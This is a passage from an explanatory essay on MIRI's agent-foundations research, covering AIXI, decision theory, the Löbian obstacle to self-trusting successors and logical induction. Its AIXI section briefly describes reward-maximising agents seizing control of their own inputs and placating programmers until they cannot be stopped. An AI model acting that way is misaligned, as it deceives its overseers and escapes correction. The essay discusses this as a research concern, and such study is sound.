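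This rule limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose that some program of *ℓ* bits generates the world, and that the learner always bets on the side with more weight. Under a suitable encoding, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Each wrong guess eliminates the programs on the wrong side, which held at least half of the remaining weight, so after *m* mistakes at most 2^(−*m*) is left. The true program is never eliminated and keeps its weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so *m* cannot exceed *ℓ*. If the world's program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the world runs.

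No computer can run this learner. To decide which programs to keep, it would have to determine whether a program that has paused will ever output its next bit, and no general procedure can do that. MIRI could accept this because it was looking for solutions in principle. The more serious problem is that every hypothesis is a program a computer could run, and the learner isn't one, so no hypothesis describes a world that contains the learner. The guarantee holds only if the true world is among the hypotheses, so it fails when the learner is part of the world.

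Shrinking the learner to a practical size doesn't remove the difficulty. A learner that simulates every program up to some size and running time needs more time than any one of those programs. A step-by-step simulation of a world that contains the learner takes even longer, so it is not among the programs the learner simulates.

Soares and Fallenstein called the missing theory "naturalized induction". It would have to specify which environments contain a given algorithm, which of those are simple, and how to score a learner inside one. Even the first part is hard. Nobody had a general rule for finding an algorithm in an arbitrary physical world, although people readily agree that a laptop is running a certain program.

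Hutter's AIXI adds action to Solomonoff's scheme. On each turn the agent chooses an action *a* and receives an input *e*, which includes a reward *r*(*e*). The value of an action is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*e* | *a*) × [*r*(*e*) + max *V*(*a*′)]

where the sum runs over the possible inputs, *P*(*e* | *a*) is the weighted vote of the surviving programs, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available on the next turn. The agent works out *V*(*a*′) in the same way from the longer history, and so on to the last turn. This is Shannon's method for chess with an average over inputs where he had the opponent's best reply.

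AIXI inherits the separation between agent and world. An approximation to it that controls a robot arm might consider dropping a heavy weight on the computer that runs it. In every program it uses to model the world, the exchange of actions and inputs continues after the weight lands. In some of these programs the inputs go blank and the rewards stop, and if the agent gives them enough probability, it will leave the computer alone. But it has never experienced its own destruction, so its history gives no direct evidence for them over programs in which the rewards continue. It might generalise correctly from watching other machines break, but a person doesn't depend on that kind of luck, because she knows that her thinking happens in her head.

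The framework's use of rewards also causes problems. Shane Legg and Hutter had used this framework in 2007 to define a universal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by how much reward it collects across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was the right type of formula, but objected that the highest scorers would probably be agents that seize control of their own inputs. Punishing attempts to do so would only give the agent a reason to placate its programmers until they could no longer stop it. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a score that depends on what happens in the world rather than on what the agent observes.

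This raises the diamond problem again, which Soares and Fallenstein called "ontology identification". An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a description uses. The problem is to take a goal stated in one ontology and find what it refers to in a world-model built from another. The mismatch can be worse than it is for diamond. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose an engineer of that time had told a machine to store as much caloric as possible in a tank. Once the machine learns that heat is the motion of molecules, its model no longer contains caloric. A person would keep filling the tank with hot material, because she knows the purpose of the instruction. The machine could just as consistently conclude that every tank is equally empty and that all its plans are equally good. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an agent needs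 an explicit mechanism for handling changes in its ontology, and cited a 2011 work by Peter de Blanc in support.

If both problems were solved, designers would have a formula for how well any proposed agent achieves a stated goal in a world that contains the agent. They could then say what ideal a practical design approximates, and reject designs that, like AIXI, aim at something else. They could not use the formula to measure how closely a particular machine approximates the ideal, because evaluating it would probably take unlimited computing power, and a trained neural network doesn't store its world-model as a list of programs with known lengths. Their confidence in a machine would also be conditional on its goal, since a machine that reliably turns everything into diamond would score very well if its goal were to make diamond.

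### Choosing when others can predict the choice

A good decision can be defined as the available action that would lead to the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that this definition is hard to apply to a deterministic program in a deterministic world, because the program will take exactly one action. Comparing that action with the others requires describing a world in which the program does something that, given its code and its inputs, it does not do. Soares and Fallenstein did not know of any theory that described such worlds correctly.

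Philosophers have argued about a version of this difficulty since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent facing a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time and has already left, put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B, and otherwise put nothing in it.

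An evidential decision theorist asks what each choice would tell her about the contents of B. If she takes only B, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and her expected winnings are

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she takes both, B is probably empty, and she can expect

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. With these amounts, she would do the same for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

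A causal decision theorist considers only what her action will cause. The money is already in B or it isn't, with some probability *p* that she cannot now affect. Taking only B has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both. The predictor can anticipate this reasoning and will almost always have left B empty, so she almost always gets only $1,000.

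Newcomb's problem alone would favour the evidential theory, but the smoking lesion problem turns the tables. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, which people without the lesion get only 1% of the time. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be bad news about her lesion, and so gives up a pleasure without improving her chances at all. A causal decision theorist smokes. (Some refined versions of the evidential theory also recommend smoking, but they recommend taking both boxes too.)

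Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Their functional decision theory tells an agent to ask which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result, while causal decision theory tells her to ask which physical act would. They illustrate the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. Similarly, the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate model of the agent, so the prediction matches the agent's choice as one display matches the other. The lesion doesn't calculate anything about the agent and is only correlated with smoking.

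Yudkowsky and Soares express this with a technique of Judea Pearl's for reasoning about interventions. Causal decision theorists draw a diagram of what influences what, set the point for the act to "one box" or "two boxes", and recompute only what lies downstream. The prediction does not lie downstream of the act, so it stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares instead set the point for the output of the agent's decision function, and both the act and the prediction lie downstream of that. The agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential decision theorist, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. But she smokes in the lesion problem, because the lesion does not lie downstream of her decision.

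Other problems defeat both older theories. In one due to Derek Parfit, a driver offers to rescue someone dying in the desert if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies 99% of the time. Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist sees any reason to pay. Each knows this beforehand, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver usually rescues her. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000 and the driver errs equally often in both directions, an agent who will pay has an expected loss of $10,990 and one who won't has an expected loss of $990,000.

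The older objection to this reasoning, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. One can always invent a situation that rewards a bad rule, such as a predictor who enriches only those who choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the agent's decision, not to how she reaches it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also think calling one-boxing irrational assumes the point in dispute.

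The objection is harder to answer when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B only after predicting that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave A behind. Suppose the agent sees a thousand dollars in A and a million in B. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should leave the thousand. But the million will stay in front of her whatever she does, so leaving the thousand gains her nothing. Being the sort of person who leaves it was profitable, but it doesn't follow that leaving it is rational. A man with a violent temper may profit from his neighbours' fear of provoking him, but that doesn't make it sensible for him to start a fight when one of them takes his parking space.

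Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance, it is also rational to act as though one had done so. They add that a causal decision theorist, given the chance, would rewrite herself to stop using causal decision theory in future problems of this kind, but would still use it in any problem already under way. They deny that such a self-undermining procedure is rational, while Joyce and Simon Burgess accept the inconsistency. The two sides disagree about whether rationality is a property of individual acts or of the procedures that produce them. The puzzles don't settle this, because each side compares winnings within a different group. People who take both boxes are richer among those who see two full boxes, but people who would take only one are richer among all those who meet the predictor.

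Judging procedures seems more natural for someone designing a machine, because the designer picks one procedure and must accept everything it does. Even a designer who accepts causal decision theory would want a robot that pays the driver, provided the driver reads the robot after it is built. The philosophical objection therefore counts for less in engineering than in a theory of rationality.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit a gap that matters more for MIRI's purposes. To weigh an action it won't take, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. They had no satisfactory account of such reasoning. Their formula works only if someone supplies a diagram of everything that depends on the function's output, and they described working out that diagram from observation as perhaps the largest open problem in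 the theory. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had already asked whether a program still counts as a copy of the agent if it is written in another programming language, or if it does the same thing only 98% of the time. The theory gives a clear answer in a textbook puzzle because the puzzle's author draws the diagram, but an AI negotiating with companies, governments and other AIs would have to draw its own.

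Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people handle such questions fairly well, so workable heuristics must exist. That is reasonable, but their standard was supposed to explain why heuristics work. They also compare ideal agents that have perfectly accurate models of their situation. They expect limited agents to show similar strengths and weaknesses, but they don't demonstrate this.

A finished decision theory would let designers recognise one class of error in advance, such as two copies of a program betraying each other when both would do better by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein thought such errors worth ruling out because causal reasoning seems good enough to build a smarter-than-human system on, and that system might act badly even if it were otherwise aligned. But knowing the right theory would not show that a given machine follows it or predicts other people correctly. Soares and Fallenstein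 also gave no worked example in which the wrong decision theory alone makes an otherwise aligned system catastrophic.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could prove each change to itself safe before making it. The first difficulty is that an agent can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do, just as a chess player can't predict every move of a stronger opponent. MIRI named this limit the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and called reasoning about a smarter agent under it Vingean reflection. An agent therefore has to approve its successor for general reasons, such as the soundness of the successor's reasoning.

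In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to build a formal model of agents that approve very similar agents, which in turn approve others like them, as in a repeating pattern of tiles. They used formal logic, where a proof was the strongest approval available. Soares and Fallenstein later defended that choice by noting that people already use formal methods where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. But the two expected a practical agent to reason mostly with probabilities.

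The model ran into a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system strong enough to do arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

T can prove □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Adding "not φ" to T as an axiom gives a consistent system, since otherwise T would prove φ. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ, because it proves both □φ → φ and "not φ". But "T does not prove φ" is equivalent to "T plus 'not φ' is consistent", so the enlarged system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

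Löb's theorem can also be useful. Suppose two programs that can read each other's source code play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each cooperates exactly when it can find a proof that the other will. Let φ be "both cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so □φ → φ holds, and this can be proved. By Löb's theorem, φ then has a proof, so the programs cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein reported that Mihály Bárász and colleagues had found agents of this general kind that cooperate robustly and that opponents cannot exploit.

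The theorem is an obstacle for an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose an agent takes an action *b* only if T proves S(*b*), the statement that the outcome will be safe if somebody takes *b*. It considers building a smarter agent that follows the same rule, also using T.

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take *b* only if T proves S(*b*). This gives it □S(*b*).
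2. To approve the successor, it needs S(*b*) itself, for every *b* the successor might choose.
3. The bridge between them is □S(*b*) → S(*b*).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this bridge only for those actions whose safety T can already prove directly.

The Löbian obstacle is that an agent can't approve a successor on the grounds that it reasons in the same way and is just as trustworthy. To do so, the agent's theory T would have to prove that whatever T proves is true. But if T proved this for every statement, it would prove everything, including that disastrous actions are safe. Without it, the agent would have to prove the safety of each of the successor's possible actions separately, which the Vingean principle rules out.

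One way around the Löbian obstacle is to have each generation reason in a weaker system than the one before. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T. T₂ adds the same kind of axiom for T₁, and so on. An agent that starts in T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of descendants, but the last reasons in T and has no weaker system in the series to pass on. Extending the series infinitely doesn't avoid this, because its levels are indexed by ordinal numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

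A designer could start at level one billion, and real machines might never use up all the levels, so the obstacle might be tolerable in practice. But each more capable agent would have to trust less mathematics, in a precise sense, than its parent did. MIRI wanted to know what justifies a reasoner in trusting a copy of itself, and a large but finite number of levels does not explain that.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015), one of the papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers later assessed, implemented a better remedy in software. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal language that can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. HOL4 is a program that checks proofs written in it. Kumar and other collaborators had already described HOL inside HOL4 and proved that whatever this inner HOL proves is true in all of its models, a model being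 a collection of objects that satisfies the axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar built one particular model and had the software produce, for a given statement, a theorem that the statement means the same thing inside the model as outside. Together, these results give the implication "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove this implication about itself for every φ.

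This required an extra assumption in the outer system, that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it, and the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists. The inner system lacks this assumption, so the step between the two systems can be made only once.

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate why that matters with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If every update keeps the replacement mechanism unchanged, the designers need the bridge only once. If updates may also change the mechanism, each version has to trust the reasoning that the next one will use to approve its own replacement.

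Their solution, model polymorphism, tracks how many large cardinals a proof assumes. Let C(*t*) say that there are *t* inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) say that version *v*, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through *t* updates. The running system installs *v* only if it receives a proof that, for every *t*, C(*t*) implies Safe(*t*, *v*). Inferring that a statement is true because it is provable requires assuming one more cardinal, so the system can conclude only that C(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t*, *v*).

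But installing *v* uses up one of the running system's updates, so for the system to be safe through *t* + 1 updates, *v* needs to be safe only through *t*. Together with a check of the original version's own behaviour, this gives exactly "C(*t* + 1) implies Safe(*t* + 1, original)". The extra cardinal and the used update cancel out, so the original version satisfies the same condition that it imposes on its successor. For example, the original version needs three cardinals to be safe through three updates, and its successor needs two for the remaining two. The proof standard therefore stays the same from one generation to the next, whereas in the tower of systems it weakens.

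Somebody still has to believe C(*t*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar derive a model in which all of these statements hold from the existence of an even larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal. Set theorists commonly study this assumption, and few would expect it to lead to a contradiction, but by Gödel's theorem some unproved assumption of this kind must remain.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the researchers did this work partly because purely mathematical study might give a wrong idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. They did meet difficulties that the theory had not suggested, chiefly from HOL's polymorphism, its ability to state one theorem for many types of object at once. The next step was to build toy agents that reason in this way. The paper contains automation for the bridge and a theorem about updates, but the researchers left a self-modifying system for later.

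How much confidence this would justify in a real system depends on what "Safe" means. For the operating system, it means that a file stays intact, which a programmer can write down. If she can also verify the first version, the guarantee extends to its descendants, as long as the assumed cardinals exist and the hardware works correctly. Yudkowsky had hoped for this kind of assurance in 2008. For an AI with broad goals, nobody could write down the property or verify the first version. An AI trained on examples also doesn't act only on proofs, so the theorem doesn't describe how it would treat its successors.

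Another remedy is to have agents reason with probabilities instead of certainties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents, though he did not show that they tile. The paper sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility, twelve years after the problem first appeared in print. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious in 2014 because many of Gödel's difficulties carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. An agent that avoids Löb's theorem still needs a way to decide how much to trust a successor whose calculations it cannot repeat.

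### Logical uncertainty

To reason about such a successor, an agent has to be uncertain about what follows from facts it already knows, such as the successor's source code. This is logical uncertainty, the remaining topic in HRAD. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box containing an elaborate machine that takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but it assumes that someone who knows the machine exactly also knows where the ball will come out, however long that would take to work out. Real reasoners often know the machine but not the answer. An ideal treatment would spread probability over all consistent assignments of truth and falsity to mathematical sentences, but checking for consistency requires unlimited deduction, which real reasoners lack. Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive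 set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computer could even approximate it. It was not yet clear which properties a good set should have, or which were possible. Naturalized induction and comparing actions that an agent will not take both depended on an answer. MIRI made its largest advance here in 2016, with a method called logical induction.

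## What did logical induction achieve, and what does it guarantee?

Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit of π, but someone betting on whether it is a 7 would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten. Yuan (2016) used this digit in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on a mathematics blog, to introduce a result that MIRI had just published.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the sensible answer. Suppose the claim that the digit is a 7, which we can call φ, is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because in logic anything implies a true statement. When one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, so a perfectly rational reasoner must be as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, she must be just as sure that it is false. I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950.

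Researchers in and around MIRI already had partial solutions. In 2012 Abram Demski, who agreed to join MIRI four years later, described a computable procedure whose probabilities become consistent if it runs forever. In 2014 Paul Christiano worked on letting a reasoner ignore an implication until someone has proved it, which leaves open what the reasoner should believe before then. By early 2016 MIRI had simple algorithms for two more specific abilities. One was recognising patterns in what is provable, for example that exactly one of three statements must be true, before anyone can tell which. The other was recognising statistical patterns, such as the apparent randomness of π's digits. To MIRI's surprise, the algorithms for one seemed incompatible with those for the other. Scott Garrabrant was trying to achieve both at once when he thought of logical induction on his walk to work, as MIRI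 (2016) recounted in a public question session that October.

### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a deductive process, which releases proved statements day by day, like a database where mathematicians file machine-checked proofs. In the standard example, day *n* brings every theorem that has a proof of at most *n* characters from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic. The reasoner has to form good beliefs about statements the process hasn't released.

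She expresses her beliefs as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day she posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means she gives the sentence a 75% probability.

Traders then look for mistakes in the prices. A trader is a program that, on each day *n*, produces a strategy for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day *n* cannot exceed some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price never makes it switch abruptly from buying to selling.

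Many sentences are never proved or disproved, so a trader's shares have no obvious value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "plausible world", meaning any assignment of true and false to all sentences that obeys the elementary rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has released so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

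Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and the profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day, so these prices violate the criterion.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose that "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

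The criterion relaxes the requirement in an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker construct a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which she is certain to lose. But a bookmaker can always construct one if he has finished a calculation that she hasn't, so only someone who knows every logical fact is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no strategy a computer can produce efficiently will cause her unlimited losses.

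### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It is not obvious that a computer program could set such prices, because there are infinitely many traders and each reacts to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a program in stages, starting with a single trader.

Let *p* be the price of a sentence and *T*(*p*) the number of shares the trader orders at that price, negative if it sells. The market maker considers the adjustment

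*p* → max(0, min(1, *p* + *T*(*p*)))

which raises the price if the trader wants to buy, lowers it if the trader wants to sell, and keeps it between 0 and 1. If the trader orders 0.6 − *p* shares, for example, the adjustment leaves the price alone only at 60 cents, where the trader orders nothing. A trader who always wants to buy pushes the price to $1, where buying can't make a profit.

With many sentences, the prices form a point in a many-dimensional cube, and the adjustment maps each point in the cube to a point in the cube. A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous map like this leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it gains nothing in any world. The traders' orders must be continuous for the theorem to apply. The program can't always find the exact point, so it searches for prices close enough that the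 trader gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars on day *n*, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.

The program next combines all the efficient traders into one "trading firm". For each trader it makes copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. The firm gives the copy of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars a weight of 2^(−*k*−*b*), and considers only the first *n* traders on day *n*. The most that the firm can lose through all of its copies together is the sum of

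*b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*)

over all *k* and *b*, which is $2.

Suppose that some efficient trader could exploit the market. A copy of that trader with a large enough budget makes the same trades and the same unlimited gains. If the copy is of trader number 5 and has a budget of $3, the firm receives 1/256 of its gains and loses at most $2 on everything else, so the firm's gains are also unlimited. But the program sets prices that keep the firm's total gain below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

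The proof is short given what it establishes, but the program is far too slow to use. For each set of prices it tries, it has to check what the firm would gain or lose under every relevant assignment of true and false. If the firm's orders involve 100 sentences, there are 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30, and the firm takes on more traders every day. A designer could make the program faster by admitting only traders that meet a stricter time limit, but it would then detect fewer patterns.

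### Why the price of a distant digit approaches ten cents

Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence of sentences about the digits of π. The *n*th sentence states that the digit in position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7. Each sentence is easy to write down, but the Ackermann function, Ack, grows so quickly that only the first few can be checked in practice.

Suppose the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* keeps returning to 15 cents, and one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells a share each time gains about 5 cents per sale. Over a thousand sales, the trader takes in $150 and pays out about $100 once the digits are known. If the price kept returning to 6 cents, a buyer would gain about 4 cents per share. At 10 cents, neither buying nor selling is profitable.

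The trader must also limit its losses. Until the digits it has bet on are known, all of its open bets lose in some plausible world, so it can keep only a few open and must wait for results before making more. The wait might be longer than the age of the universe, but the criterion depends only on whether the gains are eventually unlimited.

The argument assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved this about π. If there were a fast rule for predicting the digits, one of the traders would already be using it, and the price would eventually follow the rule instead. Other traders keep prices consistent with each other. If the shares for the ten possible values of one digit cost $1.20 in total, a trader could sell one of each and make a certain profit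 of 20 cents, since exactly one share will pay out $1.

Once the deductive process proves or disproves a sentence, its price goes to $1 or $0. While the digit is still unknown, the price is ten cents once the market has recognised the pattern. The theorem doesn't give the day on which the market recognises it, so it doesn't guarantee the price of any one sentence on any given day, including the one about Yuan's digit.

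### The other theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of the other properties the same way, by describing a trader that would profit without limit if the property failed.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60, and gain 20 cents each time.

In the limit, the prices are also coherent. Every theorem has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and the probabilities of two incompatible sentences add up to the probability that one of them is true. Demski's 2012 procedure already had this property. Limits alone are a weak test, because a program that gave every sentence probability 0 until someone proved it, and 1 afterwards, would also give every theorem probability 1 in the limit, without ever predicting a theorem before its proof.

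The provability induction theorem shows how logical inductors do better. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, where the first takes one day to prove, the second ten days, the third a hundred, and so on. The *n*th theorem's price on day *n* still approaches $1, although its proof will not arrive until long afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas without proof after checking enough of the earlier ones. The theorem also applies to a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even if no general proof of this exists. The market comes to put a high price on the claim that the program will give one of those outputs for each new input, well before anyone has run it on that input.

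The calibration theorem concerns claims that the market prices at, for example, about 80 cents. If the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. The condition is necessary because even a good reasoner can look badly calibrated. For example, claims might come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each batch has its own unpredictable digit and all its claims are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. The right probability for each claim is 50%. But the latest batch always contains about 90% of the claims so far, so after each batch the proportion of true claims is either at least 90% or at most 10%, and it never converges. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion comes close to the stated probability infinitely often.

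Because prices are numbers that a program computes, there are also sentences about the prices themselves. For example, a sentence can be true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 80 cents. Traders could profit by buying it if the price were clearly below 80 cents, since it would be true, and by selling it if the price were clearly above, since it would be false. In a logical inductor, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

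Garrabrant and colleagues call the last of these properties self-trust. Even if the market currently gives a claim a low probability, its present probability for the claim, conditional on its giving the claim more than 95% on some later date, is approximately 95% or more. The precise version makes an exception for paradoxical sentences like the one about 80 cents. This is the result closest to Vingean reflection, because the reasoner relies on its later beliefs without repeating the calculations behind them. By Löb's theorem, a formal proof system can't do this in general. The inductor can, because its trust never amounts to certainty. Similarly, for any computable length, it comes to expect that no proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms is shorter than that length, but its probability that the axioms are consistent always stays below 1.

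The self-trust theorem covers less than an AI would need to approve a successor. It applies to the later beliefs of the same program, but a successor may run a different one. It also covers only beliefs, not goals.

### What the guarantees are worth

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements for good reasoning about logical facts, many of them decades old. They designed their algorithm to meet two of these, being computable and being impossible for efficient traders to exploit, and ten more followed from those two. This is good evidence that the exploitation criterion captures something real, much as the Dutch book argument gained support because it implies so many of the laws of probability.

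The requirements that logical induction misses matter for a machine that has to act. The algorithm is not efficient, and it has no way to direct its computation to the question a decision depends on. Functional decision theory also needs sensible answers about impossible cases, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, and it was unclear whether the algorithm gives them.

Almost all of the guarantees are about the long run. In the theory, "in a timely manner" means that the error on the *n*th sentence on day *n* eventually falls below any given size, with no limit on how long that takes. One theorem shows that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are replaced with nonsense on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on the 23rd day, but the theorem applies equally to the first trillion days. The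 algorithm they constructed behaves better than that, but they describe its convergence bounds as poor.

So no finite record of a system's behaviour could show whether it meets the criterion. Engineers would have to prove from the design that it does, and even then they would learn nothing about what the system will believe next year. Logical induction provides no assurance for any real machine, whereas the learning-theory guarantees that a LessWrong reader proposed to Soares in 2015 at least state how many examples are enough.

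MIRI itself called the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical." It compared the algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which also cannot be run in practice but which, in MIRI's view, led to practical methods that combine many predictors. It made this claim in a footnote and did not trace the influence. In the October question session, MIRI staff answered a joking question about proving AIs friendly by saying, more seriously, that the main challenges lie in design rather than verification. Their explanation also fairly describes the logical induction theorems. They said one could probably prove that some component's error rate vanishes under certain assumptions, but it was not yet clear how useful such proofs would be.

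The defence is that researchers previously had no satisfactory account of what they were trying to approximate and now had a good part of one. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that logical inductors give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, though not a full answer. He thought this relevant because AI systems might also use probabilities to reason about mathematics. He explained that such work aimed to resolve confusions, which MIRI by then called deconfusion, rather than to say directly how to build an aligned system. He had told the 2016 session that he would have been thrilled by serious progress on any of five open problems within five years, and that Garrabrant had "promptly" made such progress on two, perhaps three.

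MIRI proposed using logical induction to help an AI infer what people want from what they do, which bears directly on alignment. An AI doing this usually models people as perfect reasoners, so when a chess player makes a losing move, it might conclude that she wanted to lose. Logical induction offers a model of someone who doesn't yet know everything that follows from her beliefs. But the player has only minutes to choose a move, and the theorems only describe what happens eventually.

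The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called the work on logical induction a "major 130-page paper" on a question that his readers kept raising. Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported at the October session that Aaronson thought it important and theoretically interesting, but that Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that logical uncertainty was likely to matter for safety. These judgements are compatible, since Aaronson was assessing the theory and the advisers were assessing its usefulness for safety. Even Anna Salamon, a sympathetic member of MIRI's board, described the result as having "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all", though she added that MIRI had anxiously checked that it wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

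Soares traced his disagreement with Christiano, one of those advisers, to a more general one about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a correct, principled understanding of how it does its abstract reasoning. If it would be very hard, a first theory of one kind of abstract reasoning is valuable even without bounds. If people can align a system by training and checking it, they don't need the theory. The theorems support neither view. They do show that a computable reasoner can have a form of trust in its own future beliefs without falling into paradox. That is useful to know, but it is far from a sufficient reason to trust a particular machine.

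### Later work

The first extensions came within weeks. A newsletter (MIRI, 2016) listed four posts on MIRI's research forum, including one on inductors that trust their own limiting beliefs and one showing that the set of logical inductors is not convex. Averaging the prices of two logical inductors therefore does not always produce a logical inductor, so an efficient trader may be able to exploit the average even though none can exploit either original. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gave a shorter account of the original theory.

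Work on the idea has continued outside mathematics. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and addresses the related problem of running prediction markets on claims that can never be settled. If a market paid out only on proof, its prices would reflect the chance that a sentence is provable, not that it is true. Logical induction avoids this by considering what shares would be worth in each plausible world. A sentence that nobody can prove may therefore still have a substantial probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 in the limit.

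Trust between different agents has proved harder than trust in one's own later beliefs. In 2018 Soares reported that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem, but MIRI had not yet published the solution. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport were still working on tiling in 2025.

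## What did Open Philanthropy's 2016 review find?

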